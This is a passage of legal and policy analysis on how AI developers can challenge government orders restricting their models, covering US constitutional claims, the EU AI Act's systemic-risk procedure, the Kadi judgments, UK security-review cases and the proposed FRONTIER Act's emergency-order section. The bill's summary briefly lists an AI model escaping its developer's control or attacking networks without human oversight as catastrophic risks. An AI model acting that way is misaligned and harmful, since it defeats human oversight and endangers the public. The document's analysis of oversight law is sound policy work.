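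Selling access to a model that stays on the company's servers raises a different question, because customers receive the model's text but not its weights. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, just as it protects what they write with other tools. An order that switches off a chatbot for everyone therefore stops much lawful expression, including essays and political advice unrelated to hacking. The developer could argue that officials should have required a filter on hacking requests instead. The government would answer that it is regulating a dangerous service and that customers can write the same essays with another model.

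Much would depend on whether judges thought the restriction targeted the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit rule for large park events did not need the *Freedman* safeguards, because it applied regardless of what participants wanted to say. Officials could describe a test of hacking ability the same way, since it ignores the opinions a model expresses. The developer could reply that officials fear the information in the model's answers. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* gives that argument some support, because the Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups as a restriction on the content of speech, though it still upheld the ban.

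If *Freedman* did apply, the June order would have had little chance of surviving, because it had no time limit and Commerce did not have to justify it to a judge. A law could meet the standard fairly easily by letting officials stop a release for, say, ten days and requiring them to prove their case in court to extend the delay. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models, partly because its procedures would protect developers. The case for a short delay is strongest for weights, since nobody can recall them after publication.

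A court may not get to decide any of this if the government lifts the order first. The Damnjanovics argued that the secrecy orders violated their freedom of speech, but the judge dismissed that claim because the Air Force had already lifted the orders. Anthropic's models were fully released from the export order after 18 days. Nestor proposes preserving such claims after an order ends, so that the government could not avoid a ruling by lifting the order.

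### Whether a shutdown order is a taking

A developer may be able to get payment under the Takings Clause where no statute provides it. The developer would not have to prove that officials made a mistake, because the clause applies even when the government has a good reason to take the property.

The government would most clearly owe compensation if it ordered a developer to hand over a model's weights for the government's own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. A shutdown order is different because the developer keeps the weights and loses only the right to use them in certain ways. Courts usually judge such restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), considering the owner's financial loss, how far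 the restriction upsets reasonable expectations about the investment, and the character of the government's action.

A temporary shutdown would rarely pass this test. A two-month shutdown would cost the developer of the hypothetical coding model about $180 million, which is 6% of the value of its business if the business is worth $3 billion. The Supreme Court has upheld regulations that reduced the value of land by 75% or more. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), it held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking.

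A permanent ban would give the developer a better argument, especially if the model had cost billions of dollars and had no other use. Evidence that officials had approved the release, as one person close to Anthropic said they had for Fable 5, would help show that the developer reasonably expected to sell it. The government would reply that it was preventing harm to the public. It could also cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court remarked that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless.

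Export controls are even harder to challenge as takings. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government had withdrawn a company's permits to import assault rifles. The Federal Circuit refused compensation because the company had no property right in importing them. The government could argue that a developer similarly has no property right in serving foreign customers. But that argument would be weaker for an order like the one in June, which in practice also cut off Americans.

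The secrecy-order cases are of little help to developers. Maune reports that some courts and scholars doubt that an order alone is a taking, although others find a taking in the rule that lets an agency hold back 25% of what it thinks it owes. The inventor can sue for that 25%, so the stronger complaint is about the cost and delay of suing. A law guaranteeing payment for mistaken shutdowns would spare developers much of this uncertainty, but the bills before Congress do not provide for such payment.

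A developer would also usually have to finish challenging the order before seeking compensation for a taking. Large takings claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot hear one while another court is considering a suit against the government over the same facts. A developer making a takings claim also has to accept that officials had the authority to act, but one trying to get its model back will often argue that they did not.

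## Contesting security decisions in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act sets out how a developer can dispute an official finding about what its model can do, which no American statute in force does. The procedure covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is a safety category rather than a security one. This classification doesn't keep a model off the market, but it requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so a French or German minister who wanted to restrict a model on security grounds would have to use national law.

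### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

*Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

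Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold. The developer could work this out before training began, whereas the threshold in the American capability test is classified.

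When the Commission designates a model by decision, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reprints. They are the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a developer can't calculate the result in advance, but the developer does know which facts to dispute.

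The European Commission can change the computation threshold without a new Act. It says it could adjust the number or add further thresholds so that the category still singles out the most advanced models.

### Disputing the classification

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. With the notification, the provider can submit arguments to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

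Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider's argument about the classification must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the 200-billion-parameter model performed far below the leading models on a wide range of tests, its developer would have a good case. A filter that blocked hacking requests would probably help much less.

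Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. It also does not provide for a hearing or an independent decision-maker, so the provider has to persuade the same institution that enforces the rules.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated by decision can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

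This right of reassessment covers only designations by decision. Article 52 does not expressly extend it to a provider whose model met the capability condition and whose counter-argument failed. The six-month wait is about ten times the duration of the June export order against Anthropic, but the provider can keep selling its model in the meantime.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) dates the change to July 27, and the Commission's text as of that day marks no changes to Article 52. It is not publicly known whether any provider has used the procedure, so developers have no public precedent for how much evidence is enough. The Commission must publish a list of models in the category, which could help a developer argue that officials treated similar models differently.

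Article 52 creates no appeal of its own, so a provider would have to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the Commission's decision under the ordinary procedure in the EU treaties. The provider has two months to sue, and the decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it.

EU judges are usually reluctant to redo a technical assessment, but they check carefully how officials made it. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university sought to import an electron microscope duty-free. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against the Commission because the Commission's expert advisers lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had no chance to explain its position, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. A developer could make similar complaints if officials misread a benchmark and never asked the developer's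 engineers about it.

### What the Kadi judgments require

The Court of Justice relied on the microscope case again when it reviewed a much harsher measure, the EU's freeze on the assets of the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. The EU imposed the freeze because a United Nations committee had listed him in 2001 as an associate of Osama bin Laden.

The EU had told Kadi nothing about the evidence against him. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that in September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but kept it in effect for three months so that officials could correct the procedure. The UN committee then allowed the EU to send him a summary of its reasons. Kadi disputed them, but the Commission listed him again that November, so he remained on the list despite winning on procedural grounds, as Hesai did in the United States.

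Kadi sued again and won in the General Court. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on July 18, 2013, according to FRA's *Commission v Kadi*. The Court of Justice held that officials must give the listed person at least a summary of the reasons, let the person respond, and examine the response carefully and impartially. For a first listing, officials may take these steps after listing the person, because advance warning would let the person move the money. They must take them before renewing a listing.

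If the person sues, officials have to prove their reasons. The person does not have to disprove them. The judges handle secret evidence in stages:

1. They may ask for any relevant evidence, and officials cannot refuse to show it to them merely because it is secret.
2. They decide whether there is a good reason to keep it from the person. If there isn't, and officials still refuse to disclose it, the judges decide the case without it.
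3. If secrecy is justified, they consider a substitute such as a summary. They also ask whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.
4. They uphold the listing if at least one reason is specific, supported by evidence and sufficient by itself. Otherwise they annul it.

The Commission had no evidence to show the judges, because the UN committee had given it only the summary. One allegation was that Kadi owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists. The judges found it too vague because it named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The other allegations were specific enough to answer, but the judges found none of them substantiated, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

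This review is more demanding than the one American courts usually apply to security designations, and it could make restrictions harder for governments to defend. Suppose the EU blacklisted an AI company because an allied intelligence agency reported that its model had helped to attack a power grid. If the ally refused to hand over the test logs, the judges might have to disregard the allegation even if it was true. Advocate General Yves Bot advised the court in Kadi's case to apply a lighter review, but the judges declined.

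Kadi's victory also came too late to free his money, because the UN had removed him from its list in October 2012, nine months before the final judgment. The court still ruled on the case because annulling the listing could restore his reputation. An American developer whose restriction has already ended may find it much harder to get such a ruling.

The *Kadi* rules would apply most clearly to a developer on an EU sanctions list. A systemic-risk classification does less harm than an asset freeze, so judges might review its factual basis less strictly.

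### The National Security and Investment Act

Britain has no counterpart to Article 52. An AI company is more likely to face a security order there when someone buys it or its technology. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can block, undo or attach conditions to the purchase of a company or of assets such as software and algorithms. The power depends on a change of control, so the minister could not use it to shut down a chatbot merely for being good at hacking.

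In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), the High Court describes how the UK government reviews a purchase that may threaten national security. The minister first "calls in" the purchase. Officials then have 30 working days to assess it and can add another 45, not counting time spent waiting for information they have demanded. An interim order can preserve the status quo during the assessment. Before making a final order, the minister must consider any representations from the parties and find that a risk to national security probably exists. The minister must also reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

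A company that objects to an order has 28 days to ask the High Court for judicial review. It can also later ask the minister to change or revoke the order, but the minister need not consider the request unless circumstances have changed materially. Breaching an order is punishable by up to five years in prison.

Judicial review in Britain is broadly a check on the process and not the merits, as Covington's *Five takeaways from the first court challenge* (2025) describes it. But judges decide for themselves whether the procedure was fair and, if an order interferes with a human right such as the right to property, whether the order is proportionate. To decide proportionality, they ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the order helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. They give great weight to the government's answers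 on national security.

### LetterOne's forced sale

LetterOne, an investment group registered in Luxembourg whose founders are Russian, was the first company to challenge a final order. In January 2021, it paid £100 for a British shell company, later called Upp, to build a broadband network in eastern England. A senior official had told the group that she could not imagine the minister calling the deal in.

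Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the government's view. Britain sanctioned four of the founders. Two of them sold their stakes, worth more than $7 billion in total, to a fifth, unsanctioned founder. They appear to have lent him the money and kept a right to buy the shares back within ten years. The other two kept their shares but left the board and lost access to LetterOne's offices and computer systems.

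The minister called in the purchase on May 5, 2022. Officials feared that Russia could pressure the owners to obtain customer data, disrupt the network or influence the company's decisions. On October 10, they told LetterOne in general terms that the risk came from who owned the network, and listed the remedies they were considering, including a forced sale. LetterOne made three sets of written representations and met officials twice.

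Officials told the minister that LetterOne could either sell Upp or keep it under controls that included restricted access to information, government approval of directors, outside audits and a channel for whistleblowers. Experts at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, concluded that the controls would not meaningfully reduce the risk. On December 19, the minister ordered LetterOne to sell Upp.

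LetterOne sued on the last permitted day. It complained that officials had released summaries of their main assessments only during the lawsuit. Its lawyers argued that if the summaries were safe to release in court, officials could have shown them to LetterOne before the decision. They relied on *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which the Supreme Court found for an Iranian bank partly on that reasoning.

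Mrs Justice Farbey rejected the argument in November 2024. She held that the government owes a company less disclosure before a decision than it does in litigation. She thought LetterOne had known the gist of the concern and had been able to argue against a sale. From a developer's perspective, this is a weak point in the ruling, because knowing that officials worry about a model's hacking capabilities is much less useful than knowing why their experts think a proposed filter would fail.

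Farbey also found the order proportionate. LetterOne had argued that company law and the proposed controls would stop the owners from interfering with Upp. She replied that the government could also worry about people who ignored such rules and used deceit or manipulation. LetterOne had weakened its case by insisting on keeping three seats on Upp's board.

The only issue left on appeal was compensation. LetterOne had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023, ten months before the High Court heard the case, for less than the £143.7 million it had invested. Bidders knew it had to sell, so they could offer less. LetterOne claimed the fair market value under the property clause of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, but not always the full value.

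The Court of Appeal rejected the claim on November 28, 2025, in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. Lord Justice Singh noted that LetterOne had sold Upp on the open market, chosen the buyer within limits, and kept the proceeds. Parliament had chosen not to put a compensation scheme in the Act, though ministers may give financial assistance. He also feared that working out a hypothetical fair price would slow urgent security measures.

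A developer that had to switch off a model would have no sale proceeds to offset its loss, so part of this reasoning would not apply. The government would probably argue that it was only controlling how the developer used its property. Under the Convention, such controls do not normally require compensation, even when they cause serious financial loss.

In another case, the government ordered FTDI Holding to sell its stake in a Scottish chip company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* reports that the judges accepted that there had been a procedural flaw but upheld the order. The government therefore won the first three judgments under the Act. These judgments show significant judicial deference, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation*.

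LetterOne still had far more opportunity to respond than Anthropic did in June 2026. It had more than seven months between the call-in and the final order, while an interim order kept Upp's position stable. For an unreleased model, a similar short interim order could give officials time to hear the developer without letting the risk grow.

### Closed hearings and special advocates

LetterOne was excluded from part of its own case. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a British court can hold a closed hearing, in which the government relies on secret evidence that the other side and its lawyers never see. A special advocate, who is a lawyer with a security clearance, examines the evidence and represents the excluded party's interests (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

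Special advocates can challenge the evidence and argue that the government should disclose more of it. Two represented LetterOne's interests, and another High Court judge, Mr Justice Swift, supervised disclosure. He criticized the government for formatting its summaries to look like the original documents. At his request, the government also wrote an open account of the cyber agency's role. LetterOne learned from it that the experts had rejected the controls LetterOne had proposed. Farbey wrote an open judgment and a closed one. She said the open evidence was enough for her conclusions and the secret evidence supported them.

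Once special advocates have seen the secret material, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the client, and the government can object to the request. The client may write to them through its own lawyers, but the advocates can do little more than acknowledge the letter. Asking permission can also reveal the advocates' line of argument, because the government learns what they want to discuss.

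In a dispute over an AI model, for example, a secret log might show that the testers gave the model 50 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. A special advocate who could not ask the developer's engineers might not realize how much the repeated attempts raise the score.

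Some critics reject closed hearings altogether. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, calls them inherently unfair and inconsistent with a tradition of open, adversarial trials. In a 2012 report, before Parliament passed the 2013 Act, its joint human rights committee said the government had not shown that a significant and growing number of civil cases needed closed hearings to be decided.

Twenty-five special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the attorney general in April 2024 that they would take no new appointments until the government dealt with defects in the special advocate system. The Law Gazette reported that the disputed issues included staffing and training. If advocates refuse new cases, an excluded company may have nobody to test the secret evidence.

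Parliament had required a review of closed material procedure as soon as practicable after June 2018. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*, the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley did not begin it until February 2021. He finished that December, and the government published his *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) 11 months later. It responded a year and a half after that, on May 29, 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election.

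In its response, the UK government said closed hearings properly balance open justice and national security because they let judges consider sensitive evidence relevant to a claim. Without them, a court may have to exclude that evidence, and the government may have to settle a claim it could have defended. In *Washed-up* (2024), Angus McCullough, a leading special advocate, called the response underwhelming, especially after such a long wait.

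## The emergency-order procedure in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce shut down an AI model in an emergency. The bill would also entitle the developer to a hearing within weeks and to a written statement of what would get the order lifted. Anthropic had neither when it lost Fable 5 in June. The emergency procedure is in section 8, and most of the bill concerns safety plans, outside audits and incident reports.

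### Imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 applies to any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use by the developer after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

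- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

To meet this test for the hypothetical coding model that can break into hospital networks, the Secretary would have to explain how a break-in could hurt more than 50 patients or cost $1 billion. Referring generally to a "national security threat", the phrase officials reportedly used with Anthropic, would not be enough.

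The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The harm itself does not have to be close. If a public model could help someone attack a power grid at some unknown date, the Secretary could argue that the risk is already present. The developer would reply that this reading makes almost every catastrophic risk imminent.

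The definition also leaves room to argue that help already offered by a competitor's chatbot is "publicly available". A developer could use this argument to repeat Anthropic's objection that weaker models could find the same flaws. But the bill separately excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The government could infer that Congress did not want a chatbot's answers to be excused because another chatbot gives the same ones.

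The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so if the government kept its tests classified, as it has with the NSA's benchmark, the Secretary could make a finding without such an assessment.

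### The contents of an order

Every emergency order must name the developer and the models, describe the restrictions and set a timeline for complying. It must describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk. The Secretary must also state the criteria for rescinding the order and, if the developer could remove the risk by changing something, describe the change.

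These last two requirements would have filled the largest gap in the June order, which applied "until further notice" and set no public standard for a repair. But the bill does not require the criteria to be measurable. The criterion "adequate safeguards against misuse" might satisfy the bill, although a developer could not tell whether a new filter met it. Both sides could check whether a filter met a criterion such as "the filter blocks 99% of a stated set of attacks, in a test by CAISI."

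The Secretary can limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or have it apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. The Secretary could therefore close a model to the public and leave it open to vetted security teams, as Commerce did with Mythos 5 two weeks into the June restriction. Unlike the two procurement statutes in Anthropic's lawsuits, section 8 does not require the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures before issuing an order. It partly compensates by requiring the Secretary to rescind any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could, for example, apply on the first day to have access restored for its hospital customers.

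An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly takes part in the forbidden activity, such as a cloud company that keeps running the model. Civil penalties can reach $10 million for each day of a violation, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison.

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order extends to any model made by modifying the restricted model's weights. It also covers later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs or weights. This stops a developer from making a trivial change and releasing the same model under a new name. It also means that fixing the model doesn't automatically lift the restriction, and the developer must still get the order rescinded. If the order suspends development as well as release, the developer may need permission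 even to retrain the model.

### Provisional orders and the chance to cure

The Secretary must first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to cure the problem. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary may act at once but must explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. The Secretary must then "promptly" give the developer its chance to cure.

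This resembles the rule that Judge Garcia applied in Hesai's case. It also lets the government act quickly, since officials could stop a model the same day if they thought its weights were about to leak.

The bill sets no minimum length for the notice period or the cure period, though. An Anthropic source said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down. A Secretary might claim that 90 minutes is enough for notice and an opportunity to be heard, but the engineers in the coding-model example would need ten days to build their filter. A court might decide that 90 minutes was too short, but under the bill it usually could not consider the question for weeks.

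A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another one for substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make the full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

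The renewal rule is stricter than the one for secrecy orders on inventions because each renewal counts as a new final order that the developer can challenge in court. An agency can still keep a model offline for years if judges accept its findings each time.

### The calendar

The developer has 10 days after service to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. If the Secretary issues no final order, the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after service, whichever is earlier.

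| Event | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer applies on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Service of the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Last day for the hearing decision | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses if no final order follows | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| Final order lapses, if issued with the decision and not renewed | Day 130 | Day 121 |

Courts normally cannot review the restriction until the Secretary issues a final order, and the Secretary cannot issue one before deciding any timely application for a hearing. In a slow case, the developer therefore reaches a judge only after about 40 days. By then, at $3 million a day, the developer would have lost $120 million in revenue from the coding model.

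A developer might skip the hearing to try to reach court sooner. The Secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11, but would not have to issue one. The developer might therefore give up its first chance to see the evidence and still have to wait until day 45.

If section 8 had applied to the 18-day June restriction and Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, the decision would have been due on July 13. The restriction could have ended before the hearing produced a decision and before any judge had jurisdiction.

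The deadlines do bind the Secretary in one important way, because failing to decide the hearing application prevents a final order and lets the provisional order expire on day 45. Export appeals to the head of BIS offer no such protection.

### Getting an order rescinded

The developer can apply for rescission at any time while the order is in force, and the Secretary must grant or refuse the application within 14 days. The Secretary must rescind the order if the developer has met the criteria in it, or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground allows a developer to succeed without meeting the criteria, either by repairing its model in a way they don't cover or by showing that the danger has passed for other reasons.

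For the coding model, this route could be much faster than the hearing. If the engineers finished their filter on day 10 and applied that day, an answer would be due by day 24. If Anthropic had applied on June 16, an answer would have been due by June 30, the day the restriction ended anyway. The bill would have helped Anthropic mainly by requiring the Secretary to give the company a written reason for rejecting its first repair.

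A developer whose application fails can apply again. The Secretary may summarily dismiss a repeat application unless it rests largely on new facts or facts that were not reasonably available before. Presumably, an improved filter would count as a new fact, but a longer argument for the old filter would not.

The bill sets no consequence if the Secretary misses the 14-day deadline. The restriction stays in force, and the bill does not specify whether the developer could sue over the delay. The Secretary also decides whether the repair works, and the bill does not provide for an independent test.

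The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, but does not have to publish provisional orders or refusals to rescind. Other developers could therefore study the repairs that worked but not the ones that failed. The secrecy helps a developer under a provisional order, because its customers may not learn that the government considers its model catastrophic, although they would notice that the model was offline.

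The bill does not provide for a hearing to continue after the Secretary rescinds the order. A developer that believes the order was wrong from the start but fixes its model on day 10 may see the order rescinded on day 24 and never get a decision on its appeal.

### Who decides the hearing, and on what evidence

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer does not have to prove that its model is safe, which would be nearly impossible for any powerful system. This is more favorable to developers than the EU's Article 52, which requires the provider to substantiate its case for an exemption.

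The Secretary also decides whether the Secretary has met that burden. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses the officer, and the bill does not require the officer to be independent. Under this procedure, Secretary Howard Lutnick would have ruled on his own order in June.

American law often allows the same officials to investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical licensing board could investigate a doctor and then rule on the charges, because combining the two roles does not by itself violate due process. An official who already knows the technical file can also decide faster than an outsider who has to learn it. The arrangement is harder to defend under the FRONTIER Act because no court reviews the decision until the Secretary issues a final order.

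The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence." Federal procurement rules have long used the phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. By that definition, one test in which the model broke into 9 of 20 simulated hospital networks might be enough. If the phrase instead means that the risk is more likely than not to be real, the Secretary would also need evidence that success in a simulation carries over to defended networks and that an attack could reach the required scale. A low standard makes sense in the first days, when officials have had little time to test, but less sense after 40 days.

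The bill gives developers unusually broad access to evidence. The Secretary must provide any technical assessment, any explanation for acting without notice, and "all information on which the Secretary relied". A developer could learn from these records that testers had run the wrong version or given the model a password. WuXi AppTec had to sue to see comparable records. The bill doesn't specify how long before the hearing the Secretary must provide the records, and an engineer who receives a large test log on the morning of the hearing may not find the error in time.

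The hearing provision also does not address classified evidence. Other parts of section 8 let the Secretary redact published orders for national security and send Congress a classified annex. A developer could argue that the drafters deliberately omitted a similar exception for the hearing, so "all information" includes a classified NSA report. The government would cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that the president's power to control access to secrets comes from the Constitution itself.

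The bill provides no compromise between these positions, such as an unclassified summary or access for cleared counsel and a cleared engineer. The Secretary could avoid the dispute by repeating the test with unclassified methods and relying only on those results. But if the evidence of danger came from intelligence about a foreign hacking group, there might be no unclassified substitute. The Secretary might then withhold the evidence, and the developer would have to wait for a final order before objecting in court.

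### Review by a court

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has exclusive jurisdiction. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing and expedite the case, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

The judge may set the order aside if it is arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful. This would help developers a great deal, because the export statute exempts is-informed letters from such review. A judge could check the Secretary's finding against the test records, as in WuXi's case.

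Developers may find it difficult to get an order suspended while they challenge it. Courts normally decide whether to suspend a government decision during a case by weighing factors such as whether the challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm. The bill lets the judge "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only after determining that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this rules out a stay based only on a likelihood of success. However, under another clause, filing a suit does not suspend the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which gives the developer some basis for a more flexible reading.

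Even if it sought ordinary temporary relief, a developer that sued on day 40 would not get an answer until about day 82 if it waited as long as Xiaomi (about six weeks), or about day 96 if it waited as long as WuXi (about eight).

A provisional order that never becomes final may escape judicial review. Under the bill, a provisional order is not final agency action, and courts cannot review or suspend it until a final order exists. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45, there will be no final order. The coding model's developer could lose $135 million to a mistaken order and have no court in which to challenge it. The exception to mootness for short disputes that are likely to recur would not help, because it cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld.

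The same obstacle weakens the limits on provisional orders. The bill forbids the Secretary from issuing a second one on the same facts. If the Secretary did so anyway, the developer would argue that it could sue under Section 8, which allows suits over certain federal restrictions "not taken in accordance with this section". The government would point out that the ban on early review has only one stated exception, for constitutional claims, and would probably have the stronger argument.

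That exception is narrow. It preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore go to court on day 1 and argue that Congress may not let an official stop the publication of weights without first going to a judge, as *Freedman v. Maryland* requires for films. The wording does not clearly cover a complaint about 90 minutes' notice, or a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish a critic, which was the kind of wrong Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. Under *Webster v. Doe*, a judge might still hear such claims because Congress has to speak clearly to exclude them. The government would answer that a ban on all early review with one listed exception is clear enough.

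Serious arguments support barring judicial review for the first days of an order. On day 2, the Secretary may have only preliminary results, and if a judge restored the model by mistake and the developer then published the weights, they could not be recalled. The 45-day limit also caps the damage from a wrong order. But these arguments don't justify preventing a court from ruling on an order after it has lapsed, when the ruling would create no danger.

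### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit covers any action whose purpose or effect is to restrict a model, if the alleged risk is all or a "substantial part" of the basis for the action. A restriction that bypasses the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

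When the clause applies, it would give developers the specific and mandatory prohibition that Esquel lacked in its ultra vires claim, and an express right to sue. But only the developer would have that right, so a customer in Legion LegalTech's position could not use it.

The clause would not stop restrictions on other grounds. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as covering federal restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", which matches the text. Its effect on the measures of 2026 would therefore have depended on the reasons officials gave:

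- Lutnick's June letter relied on an export-control ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and could probably have survived if a court had accepted that ground as the real one. Anthropic could have cited officials' talk of a cyber weapon to argue that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the decision. It would still have had to connect that talk to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
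- The supply-chain-risk designations rested on distrust of Anthropic and its contract terms. The clause would not have reached them.
- OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even if officials had feared a catastrophe, they would have denied restricting anything, since the company agreed.

The clause could encourage officials to be vague. An official who documents a danger of mass casualties must follow section 8, which provides for a hearing, deadlines and eventual court review, but one who alleges a less specific risk of diversion can send an is-informed letter and avoid almost all of these requirements. The hearing rule on "all information" would give officials who want to protect classified evidence another reason to choose the letter.

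Congress would have trouble drafting a much broader clause without causing other problems. Even when no catastrophe is near, Commerce needs to be able to stop a company from supplying a foreign army, and the Pentagon needs to be able to choose its software. A narrower fix might require officials to use section 8 whenever they take a model away from the general public, whatever reason they give.

The clause also does not limit state action. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The July bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, but it preserved the states' general laws.

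### The office behind the orders

The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before making a finding, issuing a provisional order or deciding on rescission, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary fills it without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries go through, so the official consulted would owe the job to the Secretary.

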